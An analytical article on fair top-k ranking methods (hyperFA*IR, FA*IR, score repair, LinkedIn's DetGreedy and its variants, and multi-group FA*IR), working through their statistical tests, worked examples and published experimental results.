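A coin never runs out of heads, but a candidate pool can run out of women. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues built hyperFA*IR around this objection. In their model, a fair list is a random draw without replacement from the actual pool. If the pool has n people, n_p of them protected, and the first j places have gone to y protected candidates, then the chance that the next place goes to a protected candidate is

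(n_p − y) / (n − j)

This amounts to shuffling the whole pool. The number of protected candidates in the first k places then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the model its name:

P(exactly y protected in k places) = C(n_p, y) × C(n − n_p, k − y) / C(n, k)

The running example is a conference with ten applicants, three of them from a protected group. In both models, the chance that a protected applicant takes first place is 0.3. If the first two places go to one protected and one non-protected applicant, two of the remaining eight are protected, so the chance for third place is 1/4, while the coin model still gives 0.3. If one applicant from each group is left for ninth place, the chance is 1/2, and the coin model again gives 0.3.

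These differences can change whether a list passes. If the conference admits five people and none is protected, the probability of this outcome is 0.7⁵ = 0.168 under the coin model, so the list passes at α = 0.1. Without replacement, the probability is 21/252 = 0.083, so it fails. There are 120 ways to place three protected applicants in a list of ten. Before any adjustment for multiple tests, FA*IR's minimum counts for p = 0.3 reject only the order with all three at the bottom, while the hypergeometric counts reject 15 orders.

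Rejecting 15 of 120 fair orders makes a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, so hyperFA*IR needs an adjustment too. The block method relies on each block of tosses being independent of the earlier ones, which is no longer true when people leave the pool. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues use a Monte Carlo method instead, which estimates the answer from random examples:

1. Shuffle the pool many times.
2. For every shuffled list, calculate how likely a count as low as the observed one is at each prefix, and keep the smallest of these probabilities.
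3. Set α_c so that at most a share α of the shuffled lists have a smallest probability at or below it.

About 1.5 million shuffles keep the estimated probabilities within 0.001 of the true values, with 90% confidence. For the ten applicants, one can count the orders directly. The adjusted test requires at least one protected applicant by place 6 and at least two by place 8, and it rejects 10 of the 120 orders, or 8.3%. The authors consider an exact calculation infeasible in general. This seems too pessimistic, since the chance at each draw depends only on how many people remain in each group, and a program could track those numbers place by place. Simulation is still easy to apply, and the authors point out that it also works for the coin model.

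The shuffles also provide a fairness score, namely the share of shuffled lists whose worst prefix is at least as extreme as the worst prefix of the real list. A low score means that chance would rarely produce such a list. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues tried it on three cohorts of students at an elite university that had recently admitted more low-income students through a government scholarship. They ranked the students by their grades and used α = 10%:

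| Cohort and protected group | Pattern in the ranking | hyperFA*IR score | Coin model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: low-income students, 58% of the cohort | Underrepresented except at the very top | 4.11%, unfair | Also unfair, but less extreme |
| Second: low-income students, 32% of the cohort | Close to proportional | Above 70%, fair | Above 70%, fair |
| Third: women | Overrepresented except at the very top | 1.68%, unfair | Fair |

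The models give different results only for the third cohort. All the women appear in about the first 70% of the list, so the last 30% is all men. This is very unlikely under the hypergeometric model but not under the coin model, because the coin model often produces lists that end with a long run from one group after the other has run out. Under the hypergeometric model, a two-sided test (one that looks for too many as well as too few) gives the same result for the first k places as for the rest of the list. This is useful where low places also matter, as on a housing waiting list.

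The result for the first cohort calls for a little caution because the authors tested for underrepresentation alone after seeing that the group was underrepresented. Testing in both directions could roughly double the score, to about 8%, which would still be below the 10% threshold. "Unfair" here means only that grades and group membership were more strongly related than a random shuffle would usually produce, not that the university treated anyone badly.

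The hypergeometric model is also less flexible about targets. In its basic form it has no p to set, because the pool fixes the expected share. To allow for a target ρ that differs from the pool's share p, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues multiply each protected candidate's chance by a weight

ω = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 − p)/p

With 30 protected candidates in a pool of 100 and a target of one half, ω is 2.33, and the first place goes to a protected candidate with probability 0.5. If the first 40 places divide equally, 10 protected and 50 other candidates remain, and the probability for the next place falls to 0.32. The probability therefore matches the target at the top of the list but drops below it further down. The authors see this as an advantage, because a fixed probability of 0.5 would use up the protected group after about 60 places and leave the last 40 to other candidates. But it would be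 a problem for an employer who must meet a quota over the whole shortlist.

The two models give nearly the same probabilities when the list takes a small part of the pool, up to about 10% by the usual rule of thumb. If a list takes 10 people from a pool of 100 that includes 30 protected candidates, the chance of choosing none of the 30 is 2.8% under the coin model and 2.3% without replacement. If it takes 50 people, the chance of choosing ten or fewer protected candidates is 7.9% under the coin model and 2.4% without replacement. When the pool is huge or of unknown size, as in a web search, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues themselves recommend the coin model.

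Zehlike and colleagues stated their problem for pools much larger than the list, so FA*IR's approximation is reasonable for its intended use. Their XING data are an exception, because they ranked all 40 people they had collected. Women make up 27.5% of the 40 economists. At that share, the chance of at most one woman in the top 10 is 19% under the coin model and 15% when drawing without replacement. Neither model would then reject the economists' top 10 at place 10, although the researchers used that list to illustrate the problem.

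## How the FA*IR algorithm builds a list, and what it costs

The table of minimum counts sets how many protected candidates each prefix needs, but many lists can meet it, including bad ones. For example, a list of the least qualified women on a platform would pass. FA*IR therefore also needs a definition of the best list among those that pass, and a way to find it.

### What counts as the best list

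Zehlike and colleagues begin with in-group monotonicity, which means that candidates from the same group appear in order of their scores, and that nobody gets into the list ahead of a better candidate from their own group. Some methods violate this. In *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (2022), Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues tested a rival method that shifts the scores of all groups towards a common distribution. On one dataset, it dropped a group's best candidate, who had been third overall, from the top 500 but kept a member of the same group who had been 341st. The researchers suspect that the method handles tied scores badly. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (2019) describes a similar unfairness within groups, possibly worst for groups with low scores, when a rule protects several attributes at once.

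The other two measures compare candidates across groups. For any candidate i, take the lowest score among the people placed above them. If that score is lower than the candidate's own, the difference is the candidate's loss:

loss(i) = max(0, qᵢ − lowest score above i)

The ordering loss of a list is the largest loss among the people in it. The selection loss is the largest loss among the people outside it, who count as ranked below everyone in the list. The paper negates these losses to get ordering utility and selection utility, so the best possible utility is zero.

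FA*IR's task is then to produce a list of k candidates that meets four requirements, in this order:

1. It satisfies in-group monotonicity.
2. Every prefix passes the test for p and α.
3. Its selection loss is the smallest possible, given 1 and 2.
4. Its ordering loss is the smallest possible, given 1, 2 and 3.

Selection takes priority over ordering because otherwise the program could reduce ordering loss by excluding a candidate who was ranked below someone with a lower score. Suppose a list has three non-protected candidates at the top, followed by seven protected candidates with lower scores. Its ordering loss is zero because any candidate passed over for someone with a lower score is outside the list.

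### Ten places, step by step

The algorithm puts the protected candidates in one queue and the non-protected candidates in another, each sorted by score. It then fills the list from the top. If the table requires another protected candidate at the current place, the algorithm takes the first person in the protected queue. Otherwise it takes whoever has the higher score of the two people at the front of the queues, or the protected one if their scores are equal.

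Suppose an employer shortlists ten of twelve applicants. The eight non-protected applicants score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82, and the four protected applicants score 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.70. With p = 0.5 and an unadjusted α of 0.1, the minimum number of protected applicants rises at places 4, 7 and 9.

| Place | Protected needed so far | Front of the queues (non-protected, protected) | Applicant placed | Place by score alone | Loss |
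|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95, 0.80 | Non-protected, 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.93, 0.80 | Non-protected, 0.93 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.91, 0.80 | Non-protected, 0.91 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90, 0.80 | Protected, 0.80 (forced) | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.90, 0.78 | Non-protected, 0.90 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.88, 0.78 | Non-protected, 0.88 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.86, 0.78 | Protected, 0.78 (forced) | 10 | 0 |
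| 8 | 2 | 0.86, 0.76 | Non-protected, 0.86 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.84, 0.76 | Protected, 0.76 (forced) | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.84, 0.70 | Non-protected, 0.84 | 7 | 0.08 |

With N for non-protected and P for protected, the list is N N N P N N P N P N. The ordering loss of 0.10 affects the applicant with 0.90, who is now ranked below someone with 0.80. The selection loss of 0.06 affects the applicant with 0.82, who was eighth by score but is now left out of the list, while someone with 0.76 is included.

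The applicant with the largest ordering loss drops only one place, from fourth to fifth. The applicant with 0.84 has a smaller ordering loss but drops three places. The applicant with 0.82 has the smallest ordering loss of the five but loses her interview.

Adjusting for multiple tests changes little here. Under the corrected procedure that Zehlike and colleagues published in 2020, the third protected applicant must appear by place 10 instead of place 9, so the last two people swap places. The ordering and selection losses stay the same.

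### Why no other list does better

It is easy to see that the algorithm meets the first two requirements. It takes people from each queue in order of score, and it never lets the number of protected candidates fall below the table. The proof that the losses are as small as possible takes a few more steps:

1. Because each group stays in order, nobody can have a loss relative to a member of their own group. Any loss comes from a comparison between a protected and a non-protected candidate.
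2. In the best list, only a non-protected candidate can have a selection loss. If a better protected candidate were outside while a weaker non-protected one was inside, swapping them would reduce the loss without breaking the table.
3. Two lists with the same number of protected candidates contain the same people. If three of the ten are protected, they must be the best three, and the other seven must be the best seven of the rest. The selection loss therefore depends only on how many protected candidates the list has.
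4. FA*IR gets this number right. It adds a protected candidate only if that person has the higher score (or an equal one) or the table leaves no choice. In the example, two protected applicants would be too few for the table, and four would raise the selection loss from 0.06 to 0.14.
5. It also gets the order right, because it places a weaker protected candidate above a stronger non-protected one only at the last place the table allows. Moving the first protected applicant up from place 4 to place 3 would put her above the applicant with 0.91 and raise the ordering loss to 0.11. Moving her down to place 5 would fail the test.

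The proof applies only when there are exactly two groups, because with more, a loss can also arise between two protected groups. It shows only that the list is the best one for the given scores, table and definition of loss.

### Running time, short pools and software

The algorithm is fast because it goes through the n candidates only once, keeping at most k from each group, and then merges the two queues. Zehlike and colleagues give the running time as O(n + k log k) if the list is much shorter than the pool. For a pool of a million people and a list of 100, almost all the work is that single pass. The one-off adjustment of α is slower, because each value it tries takes a number of steps proportional to k².

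If the pool has at least k candidates from each group, the algorithm always succeeds. With fewer, the top of the list will meet the table's requirements but the bottom may not. In the example, if the pool had more non-protected people, the four protected applicants would be enough for a list of up to 13 places, but place 14 would require a fifth. Zehlike and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that the program should still return a list filled according to the same principles, even though it necessarily underrepresents the group. Users should want to know when this happens, because the returned list can fail the fairness test.

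The FairSearch software includes Python and Java libraries as well as the Elasticsearch plugin. *A Tool For Fairness in Ranked Search Results* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the plugin works. A search request specifies the protected attribute (for instance gender), the protected value, p and α. Elasticsearch runs its normal search. The plugin then looks up the table for these settings, or creates and stores one if there isn't one already. If the results fail the test, the plugin re-ranks them.

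The plugin's sample request re-ranks only as many results as it shows. With this setting, the plugin may mostly reorder people who were already on the page. It has to re-rank a longer list to bring in protected candidates from further down. The search index also has to contain everyone's group membership, which many employers do not record or may not be allowed to use in this way.

### The score repair that FA*IR competed against

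In the 2017 experiments, Zehlike and colleagues compared FA*IR with two other ways of making a list. One was the colour-blind ranking, which by definition has no ordering or selection loss. The other adapted a method from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014).

Feldman and colleagues wanted to change a dataset so that no program could use it to work out who belongs to which group. Their method moves every group's scores to a shared distribution halfway between the originals and keeps the order within each group. In their invented example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. Afterward, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500, each two standard deviations above their group's average, both get 625.

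The version in the FA*IR experiments changes only the protected group's scores. Each protected candidate gets the score of the non-protected candidate at the same percentile, and the program sorts everyone by the new scores. In the ten-place example, the protected applicants with 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 would get 0.95, 0.91 and 0.88. If ties go to the non-protected applicant, these three protected applicants take places 2, 5 and 8. The shortlist has the same ten people as with FA*IR, so the selection loss is again 0.06. But the applicant with 0.93 is now below someone whose original score is 0.80, so the ordering loss is 0.13 instead of 0.10.

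The repair spreads the protected group evenly through the list, while FA*IR places each forced candidate as late as the test permits. FA*IR therefore has a lower ordering loss partly because it gives protected candidates worse places.

### The 2017 experiments

The experiments used four sources of data:

- COMPAS is a tool that several US jurisdictions use to predict, from a questionnaire of 137 items, whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics have accused it of racial bias. The researchers ranked 18,000 people by how unlikely they were to reoffend and took the top 1,000, as if choosing people for a pardon or a shorter sentence.
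- A German credit dataset contains 1,000 applicants, of whom they took the 100 with the best credit ratings.
- For the SAT, they generated 1.6 million test-takers from the published distribution of scores in 2014 and took the top 1,500. Women scored about 25 points lower than men on average, on a test with a maximum of 2,400.
- The XING data consist of three lists of 40 people, whom they ranked in full by their own made-up score.

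They normalised all scores to the range 0 to 1. The table below shows the six cases in which FA*IR changed the order. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for FA*IR and the second is for the score repair. "Places lost" is how many places the candidate with the largest ordering loss fell.

| Protected group (share of the data) | p | Share of the list by score alone | Share after re-ranking | NDCG | Ordering loss | Places lost | Selection loss |
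|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans (51%) | 0.5 | 25% | 46% / 51% | 0.9858 / 0.9779 | 0.2026 / 0.2281 | 319 / 393 | 0.1087 / 0.1301 |
| COMPAS, men (81%) | 0.8 | 73% | 77% / 81% | 1.0000 / 0.9973 | 0.1194 / 0.2090 | 161 / 294 | 0.0320 / 0.0533 |
| COMPAS, women (19%) | 0.2 | 28% | 28% / 19% | 0.9999 / 0.9972 | 0.2239 / 0.3028 | 1 / 278 | 0 / 0.0533 |
| Credit, under 25 (15%) | 0.2 | 9% | 15% / 15% | 0.9983 / 0.9952 | 0.0436 / 0.1656 | 7 / 8 | 0.0462 / 0.0462 |
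| Credit, under 35 (55%) | 0.6 | 24% | 50% / 55% | 0.9913 / 0.9853 | 0.1137 / 0.2123 | 30 / 36 | 0.0593 / 0.0633 |
| SAT, women (53%) | 0.6 | 49% | 57% / 56% | 0.9996 / 0.9996 | 0.0167 / 0.0167 | 365 / 241 | 0.0083 / 0.0042 |

The largest intervention was for African Americans in the COMPAS data. Their share of the top 1,000 rose from 25% to 46%, and NDCG was still 0.9858. The worst-treated candidate fell 319 places. The final share is below the 50% target because FA*IR stops at the minimum needed to pass the test, which at this setting is about 463 of 1,000 places.

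FA*IR does better than the score repair on nearly every measure, but the two methods are not compared on quite equal terms. In three of the six cases, FA*IR's list has four or five percentage points fewer protected candidates, and a method that moves fewer people will usually cause smaller losses. The cleanest comparison is for credit applicants under 25, who make up 15% of the list under both methods. The selection losses are then identical, as step 3 of the proof predicts. FA*IR still has a much lower ordering loss, 0.0436 against 0.1656, but only because it places young applicants as late in the list as it can. These results therefore don't show that FA*IR achieves the same amount of fairness with smaller losses.

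FA*IR has a clearer advantage when women are the protected group in the COMPAS data. Ranked by score alone, women held 28% of the top 1,000 places, though they made up only 19% of the data. The score repair cut their share of the places to 19%. FA*IR sets only a minimum, so it did not reduce their share.

In the SAT data, the score repair did better. Both methods had the same NDCG and ordering loss, but the worst-treated candidate fell 365 places under FA*IR and 241 under the repair. FA*IR's selection loss was also twice as large, though the difference was tiny: 20 points against 10 on the 2,400-point scale. The choice of p also put FA*IR at a disadvantage, because the target of 60% was well above the 53% of test-takers who were women. Ranking by score alone already gave women 49% of the places, which would have been enough for the full list at p = 0.5.

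In the other four cases, FA*IR changed nothing because the order by score already passed. Three of these were the XING lists. The researchers had used XING's own order to illustrate the problem, but their experiment started from the made-up score, so it doesn't show what FA*IR would have done to the lists recruiters saw. The score repair re-ordered all three, and its ordering loss for the market research analysts was 1.0000, the highest possible.

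The fourth case was women in the credit data. The 2017 paper puts their share of applicants at 69%, but the group sizes that Zehlike and colleagues reported in 2022 for a credit dataset of the same size and origin imply 31%. Someone probably swapped the labels, in which case the protected group in this test was men.

FA*IR lets the user set the target directly, which is a practical advantage over the score repair. Feldman and colleagues allow a partial repair, which moves the scores only some of the way, but the user cannot tell in advance what share of the list this will produce. The FA*IR researchers raised p step by step for credit applicants under 25 and found that this group's share of the top 100 could rise from 15% to 30% with almost no change in NDCG.

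### What a high NDCG leaves out

Zehlike and colleagues conclude that FA*IR does not cause a large loss of utility. If the scores are right, the NDCG figures support this for the person reading the list, but they provide very little evidence about the effect on the people in it.

When everyone in a list has a similar score, almost any order of them gets a high NDCG. In the ten-place example, FA*IR's list has an NDCG of 0.992, but reversing the original top ten would still give 0.954. Despite the high NDCG of FA*IR's list, the applicant with a score of 0.82 lost an interview because of the change.

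The most striking case is the COMPAS run with men as the protected group. NDCG rounded to 1.0000, yet one woman fell 161 places and roughly 40 women dropped out of the top 1,000. The 2022 paper reports a similar result for a smaller COMPAS sample, with people of colour as the protected group and p = 0.66. The one-group version of FA*IR lowered NDCG by only 0.0037, while the worst-treated candidate fell 373 places. The paper notes that the drop in NDCG is often negligible but an unlucky individual can still fall a long way.

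The FA*IR paper defines utility by the largest individual loss rather than the average, because an average can look good when many people lose nothing. The largest loss belongs to a particular person, whom the user can identify and may owe an explanation. This definition also connects the method to individual fairness, because a loss shows how far the list departs from that standard, and for whom.

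But the worst loss is also an incomplete measure. It doesn't show how many people lose. In the COMPAS run by race, about 210 people dropped out of the top 1,000 to make room for others, and the selection loss would still have been 0.1087 if one of them had lost that much and the rest almost nothing. The worst loss also measures a gap in scores, which may have little to do with what happens to the person. In the COMPAS run for women, the candidate with the largest ordering loss, 0.2239, fell one place. In the SAT run the largest loss was 0.0167, but that candidate fell 365 places, because scores at the very top of such a large pool are nearly identical. The number of places lost helps, but the papers report it only for the candidate with the largest score gap, who may not have fallen furthest.

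The losses also depend on the scores. If the protected applicant's 0.80 would have been 0.90 without bias, the applicant with 0.90 has lost nothing she deserved. If the scores understate the protected group, the losses are best read as an upper limit on the harm to individuals.

The 2017 paper mentions an alternative in which the user sets a limit on individual losses, but leaves it for future work. For the selection loss, the optimality proof implies that if FA*IR's list exceeds the limit, so does every other list that keeps each group in order and passes the test. In the ten-place example, an employer who would accept a selection loss of at most 0.05 cannot meet that limit with p = 0.5. With p = 0.4, the table requires only two protected applicants in the first ten places, so the applicant with 0.82 keeps her place, nobody outside the list has a loss, and the largest ordering loss falls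 to 0.08.

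## Fixed quotas and several groups at once

FA*IR gets its minimum counts from a statistical test, but a user can also state the counts directly. Elisa Celis, Damian Straszak and Nisheeth Vishnoi studied this general problem in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (2018). The user supplies a table with a row for every place and a column for every group. Each cell gives the minimum and maximum number of members the group may have between the top of the list and that place, and the algorithm looks for the best ranking within those bounds. A university could ask for at least one woman in the first three places and between four and seven in the first ten.

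Almost any rule about counts fits this format, including FA*IR's. As Zehlike and colleagues point out, the user has to supply the numbers, whereas FA*IR calculates them from p and α. LinkedIn chose a simpler method, which multiplies the target share by the number of places and rounds the result.

### LinkedIn's floors and ceilings

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the system that LinkedIn built for Recruiter, its search tool for people who hire. Each group has a target share p, and the shares add up to 1. At every prefix, the list should satisfy

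⌊p × i⌋ ≤ members of the group in the first i places ≤ ⌈p × i⌉

The left-hand side is the floor (p × i rounded down) and the right-hand side is the ceiling (p × i rounded up). For p = 0.3 and five places, p × i is 1.5, so the group should hold one or two of those places. The ceiling exists because any place a group holds beyond its share comes out of another group's share.

These floors are much stricter than FA*IR's minimum counts. The table shows the places by which the first four members of a group must have appeared, using α = 0.1 without adjustment for FA*IR:

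| Target share | LinkedIn's floors | FA*IR's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 22, 38, 52, 65 |
| 0.3 | 4, 7, 10, 14 | 7, 12, 16, 21 |
| 0.4 | 3, 5, 8, 10 | 5, 9, 12, 15 |
| 0.5 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 7, 9, 12 |

To measure how far a list is from its target, Geyik and colleagues use skew:

skew = ln(group's share of the top k ÷ target share)

In the paper's example, 32,000 men and 48,000 women are qualified for a job, so the targets are 40% and 60%. The top 100 has 20 men and 80 women. Men have half their target share, which gives a skew of ln(0.5) = −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) The skew for women is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. Because skew is a logarithm, half the target and double the target give skews of equal size and opposite sign. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, here −0.69, so it describes the worst-off group.

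Skew depends on the chosen k, and it is undefined if a group has no members in the top k. The paper therefore adds a second measure, which compares the group shares with the targets at every prefix and gives early prefixes more weight, as NDCG does. It is zero if every prefix matches the targets exactly, which is impossible with two groups because the first place has to go to one of them. The measure also doesn't show which group has too few places.

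LinkedIn's main algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. At each place it does the following:

1. It checks which groups would fall below their floor if they did not get this place. If there are any, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups.
2. If there are none, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that are still below their ceiling.

With two groups, this is close to FA*IR with different minimum counts and an added ceiling, as Geyik and colleagues acknowledge.

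### Three protected places or five

With equal halves as the target, DetGreedy needs five protected applicants for the previous section's shortlist of ten, but that pool had only four. If a fifth applied with a score of 0.68, nothing would change for FA*IR.

At place 1, no floor applies, so DetGreedy takes the non-protected applicant with 0.95. At place 2, each group needs one member, so it takes the protected applicant with 0.80. At place 3, both groups have one member and may have two, so the higher score wins and the applicant with 0.93 gets the place. At place 4, the protected group needs its second member. The pattern repeats to the end of the list:

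| | Order of the list | Protected | Ordering loss | Selection loss | NDCG | Skew of the protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By score alone | N N N N N N N N P P | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.92 |
| FA*IR | N N N P N N P N P N | 3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.992 | −0.51 |
| DetGreedy | N P N P N P N P N P | 5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.958 | 0 |

One non-protected applicant loses an interview under FA*IR, compared with three under DetGreedy. DetGreedy leaves out the best of these three, who scored 0.86, but includes someone who scored 0.68.

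The word "proportional" fits DetGreedy's list better than FA*IR's. In elections, proportional representation means that a party with half the votes gets about half the seats. Giving it 30% would not be proportional, even if the shortfall were statistically insignificant. One standard requirement for dividing seats is that each party gets its exact share rounded up or down, and DetGreedy applies this at every list length. FA*IR's rule is a safeguard against marked underrepresentation.

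However, the floors and ceilings are far too strict to serve as a test for bias. When two groups are each due half the places, places 1 and 2 must go to different groups, as must places 3 and 4, and so on. If a fair coin decided each place, only 1 in 32 ten-place lists would meet this condition, so an auditor who treated any violation as evidence of bias would wrongly reject 97% of the lists the coin produced. The statistical test is better suited to checking whether a ranker departs from a fair process, while the floors suit a user who has decided what the outcome should be.

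Geyik and colleagues defend their choice partly by arguing that it is easier to explain than a significance test. A recruiter who knows the gender mix of sales associates in Anchorage, Alaska, will see the same mix in the top results.

The ceiling is harder to defend if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. For example, if DetGreedy had used each group's share of the COMPAS data as its target, it would have cut women's share of the top 1,000 from 28% to 19%, as the score repair did.

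### A floor that breaks with four groups

Unlike the original FA*IR, DetGreedy handles any number of groups, but with four or more it can fail to meet its own minimum counts. Suppose groups A, B, C and D have targets of 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%. The six highest-scoring candidates come from D (0.90), C (0.80), B (0.70), A (0.60), A (0.50) and B (0.40).

At places 1 and 2, every floor is still zero, so DetGreedy takes the candidates from D and C. At place 3, 35% of three is 1.05, so A and B each need a member, but only one can take the place. B's candidate has the higher score and gets it, so A is below its floor until place 4.

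Geyik and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with two or three groups. With two groups, if both were due a member at the same place, both would have had less than their exact share of the places before it. That is impossible, because together they fill every place. With three groups, the third could have more than its exact share, but its ceiling keeps the excess below one place, which is too little for the other two both to be due a member at the same place.

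The paper offers two ways around the problem. DetCons looks ahead. When no floor is due, it gives the place to the group whose next floor will come soonest, among those still below their ceiling. In the paper's example, three groups have targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, and hold 5, 3 and 1 of the first nine places. The first group will need its sixth member by place 11, and the third group will not need its second until place 14, so DetCons gives place 10 to the first group. (A variant called DetRelaxed rounds these deadlines up to whole places and lets the higher score decide between groups with the same deadline.)

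DetConstSort instead revises earlier decisions. It counts up through the places until some group's floor rises, then puts that group's next candidate in the first empty place, with the current count i as the deadline. The candidate then moves up past people with lower scores, as long as this pushes no one beyond their own deadline. The ranking always meets the floors because the groups' rounded-down shares of i places never add up to more than i, which leaves room for each candidate before the deadline.

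For the six candidates above, with ties in DetCons going to the higher score, the methods give:

| Method | First six places | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DetGreedy | D C B A A B | Keeps the order of scores, but A has nobody in the first three |
| DetCons | B A A B D C | Keeps every floor, but the two best candidates are fifth and sixth |
| DetConstSort | D B A C A B | Keeps every floor, and only C's candidate moves down, from second to fourth |

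Geyik and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with two to ten groups. For each number of groups, they drew 100,000 random sets of targets and ran ten ranking tasks with each set. Every group had 100 candidates with random scores between 0 and 1, and each ranked list had 100 places. DetGreedy fell below the required minimums more often as the number of groups grew. DetCons and DetRelaxed met the minimums in every simulation, although nobody had proved that they always would. DetGreedy had the highest NDCG, followed by DetConstSort, which was slightly ahead of DetCons and DetRelaxed.

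Every group's scores came from the same distribution, so the simulations do not show what is lost when one group's scores are systematically lower. An employer would most want to use such a method in that situation.

### What happened at LinkedIn

LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for Recruiter because it was simple, had done well in the simulations, and always meets its minimum counts when there are up to three gender categories. For each search, the target is the gender mix of all members who match the recruiter's criteria. One model cuts the matches down to a shorter list and a second model ranks that list. LinkedIn re-ranked after each model, because a single re-ranking at the end could not bring back women whom the first model had already removed.

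Geyik and colleagues argue that this target corresponds to equal opportunity, meaning that qualified people have the same chance of reaching the top results whatever their gender. Their argument depends on treating everyone who matches the search as qualified. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that men list more skills on their résumés than women do, at lower levels of proficiency. If so, men will match more searches than their abilities justify, which lowers the target for women before DetGreedy starts.

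The company tested the system for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked results and the other half saw the order by score:

| Measure | By score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that kept every floor | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | Within 1%, no significant change |
| Messages that candidates accepted | – | Within 1%, no significant change |

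A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had roughly 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. In theory, DetGreedy should have met the floors in every search, so the remaining 5% were probably searches with too few matching candidates of one gender. LinkedIn then extended the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

This is better evidence than an NDCG figure of whether re-ranking made the lists less useful, because it is based on what recruiters did rather than on the scores. If the re-ranked candidates had been noticeably worse, recruiters would probably have sent fewer messages. The experiment therefore shows that LinkedIn could change the lists with little harm to its customers, but the totals don't show whether women received more of the messages or more of the jobs.

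LinkedIn's later statements are less specific. In 2021, MIT Technology Review still described the re-ranker as part of the product. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a company-wide framework that separates equal treatment by AI models from the wider aim of equitable products. Representative search results fit the second aim better than the first, so a commitment to equal treatment does not show that LinkedIn still re-ranks by gender.

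Researchers outside LinkedIn have since checked the results. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected rankings for a wide range of occupations, inferred the gender and race of the people in them, and used MinSkew as one of their measures. They found minority groups underrepresented near the top of the rankings.

This doesn't necessarily mean that LinkedIn has abandoned its floors. The 2018 system covered gender only, and errors in the inferred labels could distort the audit. The floors also allow some underrepresentation at the top of the list. If 30% of the matching candidates are women, DetGreedy can give the first three places to men in every search. Over many searches this adds up to a systematic disadvantage, though a smaller one than under FA*IR.

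### FA*IR for several groups

The original FA*IR compares one protected group with everyone else. Zehlike and colleagues use an example of ten invented credit applicants to show why running it several times is not enough. The protected groups are young white people and older black people, each with a target of 0.3. In a ranking by score alone, the only older black applicant in the top ten is ninth and the only young white applicant is tenth.

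If FA*IR protects only the young white group, its applicant moves up to seventh and the older black applicant drops to tenth. Merging the groups and setting a target of 0.6 doesn't solve the problem either. If young people's scores are lower, the older black applicants take the first protected places, and the best young white applicant comes ninth.

The 2022 version of FA*IR therefore replaces the coin with a die that has one side for each group. A prefix passes if

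P(X₁ ≤ x₁, X₂ ≤ x₂, …) > α

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers of candidates from each protected group, and X₁, X₂ and so on are the numbers that the die would produce.

With one protected group, this kind of test gives a single minimum for each place. With several, different combinations can pass. Suppose there are two protected groups with a target of 1/3 each, and α is 0.1 without adjustment. For the first four places, the probabilities are:

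| Group 1 | Group 2 | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5/81 = 0.062 | Fails |
| 2 | 0 | 11/81 = 0.136 | Passes |
| 1 | 1 | 21/81 = 0.259 | Passes |

By symmetry, two candidates from group 2 and none from group 1 also pass. Each passing combination has its own options at the next place, so the minimum counts form a tree instead of a table. A list with two candidates from group 1 after four places needs either a third from group 1 or a first from group 2 by place 5. A surplus in one group can thus make up for a shortage in the other, but only for a while. The probability that six die rolls all miss group 2 is (2/3)⁶ = 0.088, so every list needs someone from group 2 by place 6.

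When several branches pass, the algorithm follows the most probable one, which here means one candidate from each group. Zehlike and colleagues reject choosing the branch with the best scores because that assumes scores are comparable across groups. If a score understates black women more than white women, choosing by score will unfairly favour white women. The algorithm is not entirely consistent, because it still takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group whenever no protected candidate is due.

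The tree takes a long time to compute because Zehlike and colleagues found no exact formula for adjusting α. Instead, the program builds a tree, tests it on 10,000 random fair lists and tries again with another value of α. Even with several shortcuts, computing an adjusted tree for 100 places and six protected groups takes several weeks. Users can store and share a tree and reuse it for shorter lists, but they need a new one if any target share changes.

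The loss in ranking quality depends mostly on the targets. In the table below, cells with two figures give first the result when each group's target is its share of the data, then the result when all groups, including the non-protected one, have equal targets. "Places lost" refers to the non-protected candidate with the largest ordering loss.

| Data and protected groups | Length of list | NDCG lost | Places lost |
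|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, two age groups | 500 | 0.0354 / 0.0580 | 287 / 182 |
| COMPAS, three combinations of race, sex and age | 300 | 0.0180 / 0.1808 | 38 / 206 |
| German credit, five combinations of sex and age | 50 | 0.0185 / 0.1685 | 5 / 28 |
| Law school admission test, three combinations of sex and race | 300 | 0.0053 / 0.0207 | 136 / 220 |

The largest loss, 0.1808, came from an extreme setting in which three groups with 17% of the people were due 75% of the places. More modest targets led to much smaller losses.

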